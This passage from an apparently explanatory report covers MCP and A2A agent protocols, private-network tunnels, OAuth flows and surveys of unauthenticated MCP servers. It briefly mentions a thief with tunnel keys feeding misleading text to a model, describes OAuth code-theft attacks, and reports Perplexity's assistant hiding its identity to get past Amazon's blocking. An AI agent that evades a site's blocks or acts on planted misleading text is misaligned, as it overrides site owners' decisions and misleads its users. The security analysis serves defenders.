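   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name":"retail-agent","version":"1.0"},
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

Any of the three copies can answer this call. The drawback is that every call repeats the `_meta` block, which adds nearly 200 bytes. An agent also needs the server's list of tools before it can choose one, but the server now sends the list with a validity period, so the client doesn't have to fetch it each time.

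### Sessions and DCOM's client records

MCP's sessions were a milder form of the record that a DCOM server kept of each client. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, points out that the opening handshake was compulsory but the server could choose whether to keep a record of the client afterwards. The server could also end a session at any time. MCP had a `ping` request for checking that the other side was still there, but the July revision removed that too, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

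Some tools still need to keep data between calls. When the retailer's agent fills a shopping basket, the server now creates the basket and returns an identifier such as `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument when it adds an item. The identifier resembles the object key in a CORBA reference, which only the server can interpret, but it comes without a host or port that NAT could make invalid. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers, who published the draft of the revision in May, called this approach often more powerful than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools.

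The identifier also has to be protected. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) advises tool authors to limit what each identifier can do, check it on every call and make it expire. Expiry also helps with memory, because a server has to delete abandoned baskets at some point. DCOM used pings to solve this problem, while MCP leaves it to each programmer, as CORBA did.

The revision also made broken connections harder to recover from. Under the 2025 rules, a server could let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. Now the client loses the reply and has to send the request again with a new number. Repeating a stock query is harmless, but repeating an order could place it twice, which is the problem Waldo and colleagues described with their queue of jobs. The server should treat a closed stream as a cancellation, but by then it may already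 have placed the order. Their remedy still applies, so the supplier has to design its ordering tool to take an order number from the retailer.

### Questions from the server

Sometimes a server needs something from the client before it can finish a call. For example, the supplier's ordering tool might need a person to approve a large order. Until July 2026, an MCP server could send such a request over any stream the client had open, including one the client had opened only to listen. This worked like a CORBA callback that reused the client's connection, much as in IONA's extension to IIOP.

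It got through firewalls, but it did not work well with load balancers. The client sent its answer as a new POST, which could reach a different copy of the server from the one waiting for it.

*Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's current rules, forbids servers from sending independent requests. If the ordering tool needs approval, the server ends the call with an `input_required` result containing the question and sometimes a record of the work so far. The client asks the user, then sends the original call again with the answer and any record attached. Any copy of the server can then continue the work. Because the record passes through the retailer's software, the supplier has to make sure nobody has altered it, for instance by signing it.

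Supabase, a database company, had run its MCP server without sessions, which made it hard to ask users for confirmation during a call. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed the new method as a way to check with the user before running a query that deletes data.

OMG spent years trying to get CORBA's callbacks through firewalls. MCP's maintainers instead dropped calls started by the server, and every question to a user now follows from something the user or the agent requested. The retailer can still get an alert when item 4471 runs low, but its client has to ask for one by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request. The server keeps the response open and adds a notice whenever the chosen data changes, and the client then fetches the new figure. The supplier has to hold one connection open for each retailer that listens, and it should send an empty line now and then so that network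 equipment doesn't close the connection as idle.

### Tool names in the headers

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers in the new request repeat what is already in the body, as `SOAPMethodName` did in the first draft of SOAP. In both protocols, the server must refuse the request if the header and body disagree, which in MCP means returning HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. The Agentic AI Foundation's reason, which Dawes also gave on a mailing list in 2001, is that a gateway might otherwise approve one operation while the server runs another.

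Few if any firewalls seem ever to have relied on SOAP's header, but MCP's has a better chance for two reasons. First, the name is normally the same text in the header and the body, so a program can compare them directly. (If a name has characters that a header can't hold, the client encodes it and the server decodes it before comparing.) Second, many companies now have an API gateway that can read the header. MCP, unlike a REST service, sends every call as a POST to one address, and Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that such a gateway previously had to parse the JSON body to find out whether a request listed the tools or called one.

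The supplier can also mark arguments that the client must copy into headers. If the stock tool took a warehouse as an argument, the client would have to send a header such as `Mcp-Param-Warehouse: Leeds`, and the gateway could let this retailer ask only about Leeds. IONA's Wonderwall offered similar control over CORBA objects in 1999.

The gateway still relies on the server behind it to compare header and body. Servers that follow older versions of MCP don't do this, so under the rules, gateways that filter on headers should reject any request that declares an older version or none. This works when the supplier runs both the gateway and the server. It is much weaker when the retailer wants to control which outside tools its own agents call, because the retailer has to decrypt their traffic and then trust another organisation's server to refuse a request with a false header.

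### A2A

A2A lets one agent call another, which may belong to another company and take hours over a task. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, on 23 June, according to its *A year of open collaboration* (2026). A2A's specification lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. One agent sends another a message and can later check on the resulting task or cancel it.

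Each agent publishes a card, a document that describes what the agent can do and where to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, since version 1.0 the card has listed one or more addresses in order of preference, each with its format (JSON-RPC, gRPC or plain HTTP with JSON). The client uses the first entry whose format it supports. All three formats run over HTTP, and the specification requires them to do the same things. A retailer whose web proxy interferes with gRPC can therefore use a client that supports only plain HTTP, provided the other agent's card offers it.

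*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) dates version 1.0.1 to May 2026. A month earlier, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) had reported support from more than 150 organisations, integration with Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, and production use in several industries. But a company can support a standard without sending much traffic over it, and CORBA also had a consortium behind it.

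### Forty years of RPC

julsimon makes the most detailed technical case against MCP in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices*. The article compares the mid-2025 version of MCP with its predecessors. CORBA and Sun's RPC generated code from typed interface definitions, so programmers found mismatches before a program ran. REST made servers stateless and let clients cache replies. gRPC could trace a request through several services. julsimon describes an agent that made 20 tool calls across five services and gave a wrong answer, and estimates that finding the fault would take 30 minutes with gRPC and three days with MCP.

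The July revision answered several of these complaints:

| Complaint | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sessions make it hard to add servers | Removed |
| Clients can't cache replies | Solved for lists of tools and for stored data, but not for the results of tool calls |
| No way to trace a request across services | The specification documents a convention for trace identifiers |
| Loose data types | Tool authors can define inputs and outputs more precisely |
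| Libraries in different languages behave differently | A shared set of tests covers the official libraries |
| No safe way to repeat a call | Not solved |
| Tools have no version numbers of their own | Not solved |
| No deadlines, cost records or binary format | Not solved |

Some of the complaints were overstated from the start. Under the specification, a stdio client starts one process and uses it for the whole session, rather than starting a new one for every interaction as julsimon wrote. The missing version numbers are a more serious problem between companies. If the supplier renames an argument of `getStockLevel`, all 200 retailers' agents get the new definition the next time they fetch the list of tools. A model may well cope with the change, where a CORBA client would have failed, but nothing warns the retailer that the tool has changed.

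julsimon also predicted that companies would reach MCP's limits and build proprietary systems instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported the revised protocol, at least in statements that the project collected for its own announcement. The prediction may have gone wrong because julsimon judged MCP mainly as a system for use inside a large company, where gRPC is a strong competitor. Between companies, CORBA had typed interfaces and generated code and still lost to HTTP.

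julsimon was right that Anthropic released MCP before it was ready for heavy use. The project has replaced or rebuilt its remote transport twice in 20 months, and each time developers had to change their programs. But HTTP also developed this way, with practice ahead of the specification.

### Who controls MCP and A2A

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, including Anthropic's MCP. A2A joined on 17 August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026), so one organisation now hosts both protocols.

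MCP's new procedures avoid some of the faults that Henning found in OMG's. A proposal for the standard cannot become final until the shared tests cover it. The maintainers froze the text of the July revision ten weeks before publication so that developers could try it on real workloads. They also promised to keep any feature for at least 12 months after marking it for removal. Each request states its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support that version replies with the versions it does support. The retailer and the supplier can therefore upgrade at different times, as long as they both still support at least one common version.

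Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, doubts MCP for commercial reasons. In *MCP*, a post in the newsletter Hardcore Software, he treats it as middleware, software that connects many products so that customers don't depend on any one of them. He expects one of two outcomes. If everyone adopts MCP, as everyone adopted HTTP, nobody will make money from it directly and each vendor will add its own variations. Otherwise, everyone will adopt it except one leading platform. A company such as Workday or Salesforce gains little from supplying data to someone else's chat window, where its customers can't see its newest features, while its smaller rivals sign up eagerly because they need the customers.

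Among the companies that sell AI models and cloud services, the first outcome looks more likely so far. Moving MCP to the Linux Foundation probably helped, because rivals no longer have to adopt a protocol that Anthropic owns. The lack of direct profit matters little to the retailer and the supplier, who would rather not pay licence fees like those CORBA vendors charged. MCP Apps, added in the July revision, also addresses part of Sinofsky's objection. It lets a server supply interactive screens that the AI application displays in an isolated frame, so Workday could show customers its own interface inside another company's product.

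However, a neutral foundation can't make the owner of a popular service open it fully. Sinofsky warned of integrations that let people view data but not change it, and some advertising companies have built them. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the MCP server Google released for its advertising system in October 2025 could only read data, and that Microsoft's and Adform's were also read-only. Meta let agents make changes from launch in April 2026. An agent with read-only access can report on a campaign, but the user has to go elsewhere to edit it. The companies that limit agents to reading data may be protecting their own products, or they may be wary of letting a language model spend a customer's advertising budget.

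## How does a hosted AI reach a tool behind a company's firewall?

HTTP gets through firewalls easily when the caller is inside a company's network and the server is public, but a hosted AI model calls from outside. Suppose the supplier runs a second MCP server, at 10.0.0.20, for its own sales staff, with a tool called `getCustomerPrice` that returns what each retailer pays. The staff use Claude or ChatGPT, whose models run on machines that Anthropic and OpenAI control. An employee's browser can connect out to either provider, but when the model calls the tool, the provider has to send a request in to 10.0.0.20. As with CORBA's callbacks, the request fails because that address doesn't work outside the supplier's network and the firewall blocks unrequested incoming connections on port 443 as it does on any other port.

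### Opening the server or moving the agent

The supplier could give the price server a public name and put it behind its API gateway, as it does with the stock service. Any provider's model could then call it, but anyone else on the internet could try to, and the safety of the prices would depend on the login.

An allowlist narrows this by admitting connections only from the provider's published addresses. Anthropic's *Network requirements* gives a range of 2,048 addresses, which Anthropic's services share. Customers can't have their own addresses, so requests that a rival and the supplier's staff make through Claude may come from the same ones. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* warns that an allowlist identifies OpenAI's network, not a particular user or workspace.

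The addresses can also change. In May 2026, a change at Anthropic altered its outgoing addresses, and organisations that restricted GitHub access by IP address had connection failures for about 18 hours, according to IsDown's *Connection failures for organizations restricting GitHub access by IP address* (2026). Anthropic restored the old addresses.

The supplier could instead run the agent inside its own network, where it can call 10.0.0.20 directly. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta of this on 12 November 2026. The customer runs everything except the model, including the program that directs the agent, the credentials and the session history. Requests to the model still leave the network, either to Anthropic or to a cloud provider that offers Claude, and they include the prices because the model has to read a price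 to use it. The supplier also has to operate a server, a database and the machines where the agents work.

A tunnel is a connection opened from inside a network that then carries requests inward. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced tunnels for MCP on 19 May 2026. A virtual private network could instead join the supplier's network to the provider's, but Kurylenko (2026), explaining OpenAI's decision to build a tunnel in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, considered that far too broad a connection for one MCP server.

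### Anthropic's tunnel

The supplier runs two programs inside its network: `cloudflared`, an open-source tunnel program from the network company Cloudflare, and a routing proxy from Anthropic. Anthropic assigns the tunnel a domain such as `abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`. In the proxy's settings, the administrator maps the name `prices` to `http://10.0.0.20:8080`. A call then works like this:

1. `cloudflared` connects out to Cloudflare's network on port 7844 and keeps the connection open.
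2. An employee asks Claude what a retailer pays for item 4471. Anthropic sends the MCP request to `prices.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`, and Cloudflare passes it down the open connection.
3. `cloudflared` hands the request, still encrypted, to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts it, looks up `prices`, checks that 10.0.0.20 is in a permitted range and forwards the request.
5. The reply returns by the same route.

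Requests come in over an outbound connection, so the firewall needs no inbound rule. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that "outbound-only" describes the connection, not the requests it carries.

Cloudflare can't read the request because Anthropic encrypts it for the proxy, whose private key stays with the supplier. The setup program creates a certificate authority inside the supplier's network and registers its certificate with Anthropic, which won't use the tunnel until this is done. Cloudflare still learns the supplier's outgoing address, the tunnel's domain, and the timing and size of the traffic. Anthropic can read both the request and the reply, because it sends one and receives the other.

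By default the proxy connects only to addresses reserved for private networks. If somebody changed the `prices` entry to point to a machine on the internet, the proxy would refuse to connect. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference*, the administrator can narrow the permitted range to a single address or switch the check off.

The tunnel does not log in to the MCP server. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* makes customers responsible for protecting every server with OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account. Without OAuth, the price server would answer any request that came through the tunnel.

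Port 7844 is an odd choice, since designers had spent two decades moving traffic onto port 443. Strict firewalls block port 7844, and Anthropic lists this as one of the two usual reasons a new tunnel fails to connect. But a rule allowing it is much easier to get than the rules CORBA needed, because the company that wants the tunnel owns the firewall.

### OpenAI's tunnel

OpenAI's version needs one program, `tunnel-client`, and uses ordinary HTTPS requests on port 443. OpenAI's *Architecture* sets out the steps:

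1. `tunnel-client` sends a GET request to OpenAI asking for work, and OpenAI holds it open until there is some. This is called long polling.
2. An employee asks ChatGPT for the price. ChatGPT sends the MCP request to an address at OpenAI, where it joins a queue for the supplier's tunnel.
3. OpenAI answers the waiting GET with the queued request.
4. `tunnel-client` forwards the request to 10.0.0.20 and receives the reply.
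5. It sends the reply to OpenAI in a POST, and OpenAI passes it to ChatGPT.

The client fetches only as many requests as it can handle, and the rest wait at OpenAI. The server doesn't need to listen on a port, because `tunnel-client` can start it as a local process and communicate with it over stdio.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* limits each request to 120 seconds, including time in the queue, and the queue to 1,000 requests. The 2026 method for asking a user to approve an order fits within the time limit because the server ends the call rather than keeping it open while the user decides. A stream that waits for low-stock notices presumably could not stay open longer than two minutes.

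Kurylenko objected to third-party tunnels because they add another company for the customer to review and trust. That objection applies to Anthropic's reliance on Cloudflare, although the inner encryption partly addresses it by hiding the traffic's contents from Cloudflare. OpenAI carries the traffic itself, so no outside carrier is involved.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's tunnels were still a research preview. Customers had to request access, and Anthropic promised no uptime or support and could discontinue the tunnels at any time. OpenAI's tunnel was further along, as the company's *Changelog* (2026) lists its release to enterprise customers on 19 May and no change of status up to 24 November.

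### Tunnels and the proxies of the 1990s

IONA's Wonderwall, which also stood between outside callers and private servers, is the nearest equivalent from the 1990s:

| | Wonderwall | Anthropic's tunnel | OpenAI's tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the connection | the outside caller | the company | the company |
| Firewall rule at the company | one port inbound | port 7844 outbound | port 443 outbound |
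| Who can call | CORBA programs from any vendor | Claude | OpenAI's products |
| What it can filter on | object, operation, caller's address | host name, destination address | the configured servers |

As with Wonderwall, the outside caller gets a public name, which software at the company translates into a private address.

Sending requests inward over a connection that the company opened is closer to IONA's extension for callbacks. Like that extension, the tunnels work only if both ends use one provider's design, but this is easier to accept when one end is always the AI provider. Unlike COM Internet Services, OpenAI's client sends real HTTP requests throughout, which ordinary web proxies can handle. But a proxy may close a request that waits too long, and in September 2026 OpenAI had to improve how the client handled such disconnections.

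### Who decides what crosses the firewall?

In 1999 the supplier's network administrator decided which calls came in by writing rules for the firewall or for Wonderwall. With OpenAI's tunnel, the firewall may need no new rule. The connection goes to `api.openai.com`, which also receives ordinary requests to OpenAI's models, so the firewall can't distinguish the two without decrypting them. Kurylenko presents this as a benefit to developers, who can connect a server on a laptop without "waiting on a VPN, firewall rule, or peering change". Schneier had objected to SOAP because it offered much the same convenience.

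Much of the decision moves to whoever administers the company's OpenAI account. Creating a tunnel and running the client require separate permissions in that account, and the ChatGPT administrator separately controls who may add MCP servers. But OpenAI's instructions also cover personal accounts, and an employee who used one would not need the company's permission for any of these steps. The price server would still require its own login.

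Network administrators can stop Anthropic's tunnel more easily, by blocking port 7844. Moore argued in 2002 that new services should have their own ports for this reason. But blocking port 7844 also stops other Cloudflare tunnels, which use the same port.

Once a request arrives, the supplier can inspect it. Anthropic's proxy is the first place inside the network where the request is readable, and the logs from `cloudflared` and the proxy show how far it got. OpenAI's client keeps local logs and has a status page, but it records the full HTTP traffic only if someone turns that on. OpenAI's audit log records when somebody creates, changes or deletes a tunnel. Calls made through ChatGPT appear in the app's logs, not the tunnel's.

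Neither tunnel offers Wonderwall's control over individual operations. Anthropic's proxy routes requests by host name alone and passes the path on unchanged. If the price server also had a `setCustomerPrice` tool, the proxy would forward calls to that too. The supplier can restore that control by putting its own gateway between the proxy and the server to filter calls by the tool name in the `Mcp-Name` header. OpenAI offers finer control for internal services that don't use MCP. Its client includes a component called Harpoon that limits callers to the destinations and HTTP methods the customer has listed.

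### A stolen tunnel credential

Two secrets protect Anthropic's tunnel: the token that `cloudflared` uses to connect and the private keys behind the proxy's certificate. Cloudflare's *Tunnel tokens* warns that anyone with a token can run the tunnel. A thief with only the token could therefore attach a machine to the supplier's tunnel and might receive some of its requests, but could not decrypt them.

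With the token and one of the private keys, the thief could impersonate the proxy and read the requests, including the OAuth tokens in them. The thief could also send back false prices or text written to mislead the model. This does not by itself let the thief into the supplier's network, because requests travel from Anthropic to whoever is posing as the proxy. The stolen OAuth tokens would be useful to someone who could reach the price server or another service that accepted them.

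How long a stolen key stays useful depends on which key it is. The setup program's server certificates last 90 days, but its certification authority lasts five years, and a thief with the authority's key could issue new certificates until the supplier removed the authority. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* tells a customer who suspects a breach to stop the tunnel, archive it to cancel its token, and replace the OAuth tokens that the affected servers issued. The customer should also read the logs before starting a new tunnel.

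OpenAI's client needs a tunnel ID and an API key, and by default the key is the only real secret. Several copies of the client can share the same ID and key and take requests from the same queue, so a thief with both could presumably run another copy and receive some of the supplier's requests, along with the login headers that OpenAI forwards through the tunnel. The thief would not need a second key to decrypt them. A company can make this harder by having the client also present a certificate. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026) tells customers not to give the long-running client an administrator's key, which can create and delete tunnels.

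A careful supplier also has to rely on Anthropic, which has committed to sending Claude's requests only to tunnels that belong to the user's own organisation. If that check failed, another customer's requests could reach the price server, and OAuth would be the remaining protection.

### One tunnel for each provider

The tunnels do not interoperate. Host names under `tunnel.anthropic.com` accept connections only from Claude, and OpenAI's tunnel serves only OpenAI's products. If the supplier's staff use both, the supplier has to run software for each, with separate credentials and logs. Even within Anthropic, a tunnel created for the Claude app can't serve Anthropic's programming interface. Other AI companies are adding their own tunnels. *Securely connect Replit to your private network* (Cuoci, 2026) introduced one for Replit, a service for building software with AI, and it also needs its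 own client inside the customer's network.

This dependence is much weaker than the one DCOM created. The price server uses MCP whichever tunnel carries the request, so a company can change providers by installing another client, without rewriting the server. The risk is greater for a company that relies on Anthropic's preview and has no other route if Anthropic withdraws it.

Instead of a provider's tunnel, a company can use a general one, such as those Cloudflare also sells, which map a public host name to a private server that any provider's model could call. Because the name is public, the supplier must again decide which callers to admit. Firms that don't make models are also entering this market. In October 2026, Speakeasy (2026) announced a partnership with the networking company Tailscale to offer private connections for MCP.

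None of the providers' tunnels would let the supplier serve its 200 retailers, whose agents may run on any company's models. OpenAI requires a public HTTPS address for any plugin offered to the public, and suggests putting a public proxy in front of a server that has to stay private.

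## How do organisations decide which outside agents to let in?

Anyone on the internet can send a request to the supplier's public stock server. The supplier wants to answer its 200 retailers and perhaps nobody else, so it needs a way to tell their agents from other callers. The MCP specification uses OAuth for this.

### Consent and access tokens

Say that Dana, a buyer at the retailer, has an account on the supplier's customer site and wants an AI agent to check stock for her. The agent runs inside a client, the program that connects to MCP servers. The supplier has an authorisation server, which logs customers in and issues tokens, and which another company may run on its behalf. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange has six steps:

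1. The client calls the stock server without credentials. The server refuses with HTTP status 401 and gives the address of a document about itself.
2. The client reads that document to find the authorisation server, which publishes its own addresses and options in the same way.
3. The client opens Dana's browser at the authorisation server. The request names the client, the MCP server it wants to use and the permissions it needs, such as `stock:read`.
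4. Dana logs in and approves the request.
5. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string that it attaches to every later call.

Dana types her password only on the authorisation server's page, so the client never handles it. In step 3 the client also sends a hash of a random secret, and in step 6 it sends the secret itself. A thief who intercepts the code in step 5 can't exchange it without the secret.

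The token covers only what Dana approved. If the agent tries to place an order with a token for reading stock, the server replies with status 403 and names the missing permission. The client can then send Dana back to her browser to approve that permission.

The token should also work at only one server. Dana's client may connect to a dozen MCP servers, and a malicious one could try its token on the others. The client has to name the intended server in both step 3 and step 6, and each server must refuse tokens that the authorisation server issued for another server.

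In a related attack, the dishonest server tries to steal the code instead. Dana's client starts a login with that server, whose authorisation server redirects her browser to the supplier's real login page. She approves, the code comes back, and the client sends it to the dishonest server, where it started the login. Since July 2026, clients have had to record which authorisation server they chose, compare it with an `iss` value that arrives with the code, and discard the code if the two differ. According to Model Context Protocol, this attack is more prevalent with MCP because one client connects to many servers. Authorisation servers don't yet have to send the value, and if it is missing, a client skips the check unless the server had advertised that it would send it.

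Under DCOM, the supplier's server could verify Dana's identity only if its domain controller had a key for her account or trusted the controller that did. With OAuth, the supplier keeps its own list of customers and needs nothing from the retailer's administrators. Her agent's token can carry fewer rights than she has, and the supplier can cancel it without locking her out, whereas a DCOM program normally acted with all the rights of the account it ran under. But Dana still needs an account at every supplier she deals with.

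### Clients the supplier has never seen

In step 3 the authorisation server needs information about the client, including the address to which it may send the code. Developers traditionally register a program by hand with each service it uses. For 200 retailers and 40 suppliers, that would mean 8,000 registrations.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) keeps manual registration for companies that already have a relationship. For companies without one, MCP originally relied on dynamic client registration, where the client registers itself with a request to the authorisation server. The preferred method now is a metadata document, a small JSON file that the retailer publishes at, say, `https://agents.retailer.example/client.json`. It contains a display name and the addresses that may receive codes. The client gives the file's URL as its identifier. The authorisation server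 fetches the file, checks that it contains its own URL and lists the return address in the request, and shows Dana the display name. Each retailer's file works with all 40 suppliers, so 200 files replace the 8,000 registrations.

How well the file identifies a client depends on where the client runs. If the agent runs on the retailer's web server, the code goes to an address in the retailer's domain, so an impostor who copied the URL would not receive it. A desktop program receives the code at an address on the user's machine, so another program on Dana's computer could present the same URL and collect the code. The client can instead prove its identity by signing with a private key, but a program installed on thousands of desktops can't keep a shared key secret.

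The display name is weak evidence too, because whoever publishes the file chooses it. A stranger could register a domain and publish a file for "Retailer Stock Assistant". The supplier can limit which agents may ask by accepting files only from domains it has approved, but the rules make this check optional. If the supplier skips it, the decision is left to Dana when she reads the consent page.

### The rules from 2024 to 2026

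These procedures accumulated in less than two years. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes up to November 2025, and the project's changelog covers the latest revision.

| Revision | Authorisation of remote callers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement |
| March 2025 | OAuth, with the secret that protects the code; dynamic registration recommended |
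| June 2025 | Servers state where their authorisation server is; each token works at one server only |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents preferred; dynamic registration kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients check the `iss` value and tie stored credentials to the server that issued them; dynamic registration marked for removal |

Authorisation was optional under the June 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and remains so under the July 2026 rules. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, but that applies only to the method used by suppliers that choose to check callers. A supplier can comply with every revision and still answer anyone who calls, which is sensible for a server that searches public documentation.

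### Approval by the employer

Dana's consent is an odd basis for admitting the retailer's agent, because the supplier's customer is the retailer, which may not want each buyer deciding which programs see its purchasing data. With individual consent, a new employee also has to approve dozens of services one at a time, and someone has to cancel all those approvals when the employee leaves. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

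In June 2026 MCP's maintainers declared an alternative stable. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* gives the decision to the employer's identity provider, the service that holds staff accounts:

1. Dana logs in to the client with her work account.
2. The client asks the retailer's identity provider for a signed statement about Dana, addressed to the supplier's authorisation server. The provider checks the retailer's policy, for instance whether buyers may use the stock server, and refuses if they may not.
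3. The client presents the statement to the supplier's authorisation server, which checks the signature, the addressee and the expiry date, and then issues its own access token.

Dana never sees a consent page from the supplier. Okta was the first identity provider to support the scheme. Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code were among the first clients, and the servers included those of Asana, Figma and Linear, according to Model Context Protocol. Atlassian, which makes project management software, at first offered it only as a private beta.

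This resembles trust between two Windows domains, since the supplier again depends on how carefully the retailer manages its accounts. But the supplier exposes only one service, and its authorisation server still decides what each statement allows the holder to do. The two companies' domain controllers don't have to reach each other, because the statement travels through the client. However, the supplier again has to set up each partner. It must choose which identity providers to trust, and 200 retailers may use many different ones.

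When the retailer withdraws an employee's access, the supplier immediately stops issuing new tokens for that employee. A token it has already issued may keep working, because the stock server doesn't check with the retailer's provider whether Dana still works there. The documentation's claim that the change takes effect immediately in all clients may therefore not hold for existing tokens. The supplier can limit the problem by issuing tokens that expire within minutes.

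### Agent cards in A2A

The retailer's agent may instead use A2A to talk to an agent that the supplier runs. The supplier publishes a card for that agent at a standard path on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, its addresses and the login methods it accepts, such as OAuth, an API key or a client certificate. The retailer's software obtains the credential outside A2A and sends it in ordinary HTTP headers, so the supplier can decide who may call its agent using the same access controls as other web services.

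A card can also carry a digital signature, which lets the retailer check that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show whether the agent is good at the skills listed or whether the company behind the key is honest.

The card also describes only the agent that receives the call, so the supplier learns about the retailer's agent from the credential alone. A company that runs a directory of approved agents can list cards from both sides, but somebody has to decide which agents belong in it.

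### How many servers check their callers?

Zhou and colleagues looked for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 answered an MCP handshake correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one that wasn't an MCP server. Of the 7,973 that answered, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth.

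A server without a login isn't necessarily a mistake. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Dynamic registration was flawed on 96.6% of the servers. If the supplier lets anyone register a client, an attacker can register one whose return address is the attacker's own site, then send Dana a link to the supplier's real login page. If she approves, the supplier sends the code to the attacker. The random secret doesn't protect her, because the attacker's client created it.

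The 119 servers tested are less than 5% of the 2,428 OAuth servers, and they are not a random sample. The researchers kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because manual registration is too slow to test in bulk. They then dropped 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, 7 that behaved abnormally, and 573 that they couldn't test. Of those 573, 316 had strict corporate access controls, so the test excluded the servers that were best at keeping out strangers. The finding that every server has a flaw therefore applies to servers that let an unknown client register and complete a login. The most common flaws are also in a registration method that MCP has since deprecated, although servers can still use it.

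*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, a much worse figure. In four runs in July 2026, Padilla, an independent security researcher, collected candidates from eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, code repositories, package registries and directories of MCP servers. Padilla confirmed 640 servers, then used a testing program called Corvus to call the tools of 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting.

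Much of the gap between 40.55% and 91.8% arises because only one of the figures includes servers that lack OAuth but check their callers with a fixed key. On Padilla's measure, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be 69.55%.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the samples. Directories and code repositories contain many hobby projects, and 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed in the third run had vanished by the fourth, about three days later. A program that tests tools can also do more with a server that lets it in, so open servers may be overrepresented among the 414 audited. Of those 414, Padilla found 380 (91.8%) without OAuth. If all 226 unaudited servers had used OAuth, the share without it among the 640 would be 59%, and if none had, it would be 95%. Zhou and colleagues' 69.55% falls inside that range, so the two studies may not disagree.

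Zhou and colleagues' percentages also have a weakness, because they counted each combination of address and port as a server. More than a third of the servers with dynamic registration were duplicates, such as several copies of one service, and the 7,973 presumably include many more. Neither study weights servers by use, so these figures don't show how often an agent in ordinary use meets a server without a login. Both studies also leave out servers on private networks, like the supplier's price server behind its tunnel.

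### Signed requests from bots

An agent can avoid all these procedures by opening the supplier's website in a browser, logging in as Dana and reading the stock level off the screen. The supplier's web server receives the same requests that Dana's clicks would produce.

Browsers send a short description of themselves, called the user-agent string, with each request, and well-behaved bots include their names in it. But any program can send any string, so a bot can send the one used by Google's crawler or an ordinary copy of Chrome. Websites have tried to check these strings against lists of network addresses, but this has the same drawbacks as the allowlists for hosted models.

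Cloudflare proposed a better check in 2025, called Web Bot Auth, and an IETF working group took up the idea. It uses an existing standard for signing HTTP requests. The company that runs the bot publishes a public key on its own domain, and the bot signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site being visited and has an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and verifies the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025.

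A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key sent the request to this site recently. The site can then admit one company's agent and refuse another's without relying on addresses. The scheme suits agents that run on the company's own machines. An agent in the user's browser would need a key on the user's computer, where the user or another program could copy it.

The larger difficulty is that signing is voluntary. A site can easily block an agent that identifies itself, but one that looks like an ordinary browser usually gets in. SOAP's designers faced a similar choice in 1999, because using a separate port would have made their traffic easy to recognise and refuse.

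### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to do next. When it shops on Amazon, its requests come from the user's own browser, under the user's login.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed when its assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon once detected and blocked the assistant anyway, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed its user-agent string.

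Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and issued a preliminary injunction. An appeals court suspended the injunction and, on 4 August, cancelled it in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

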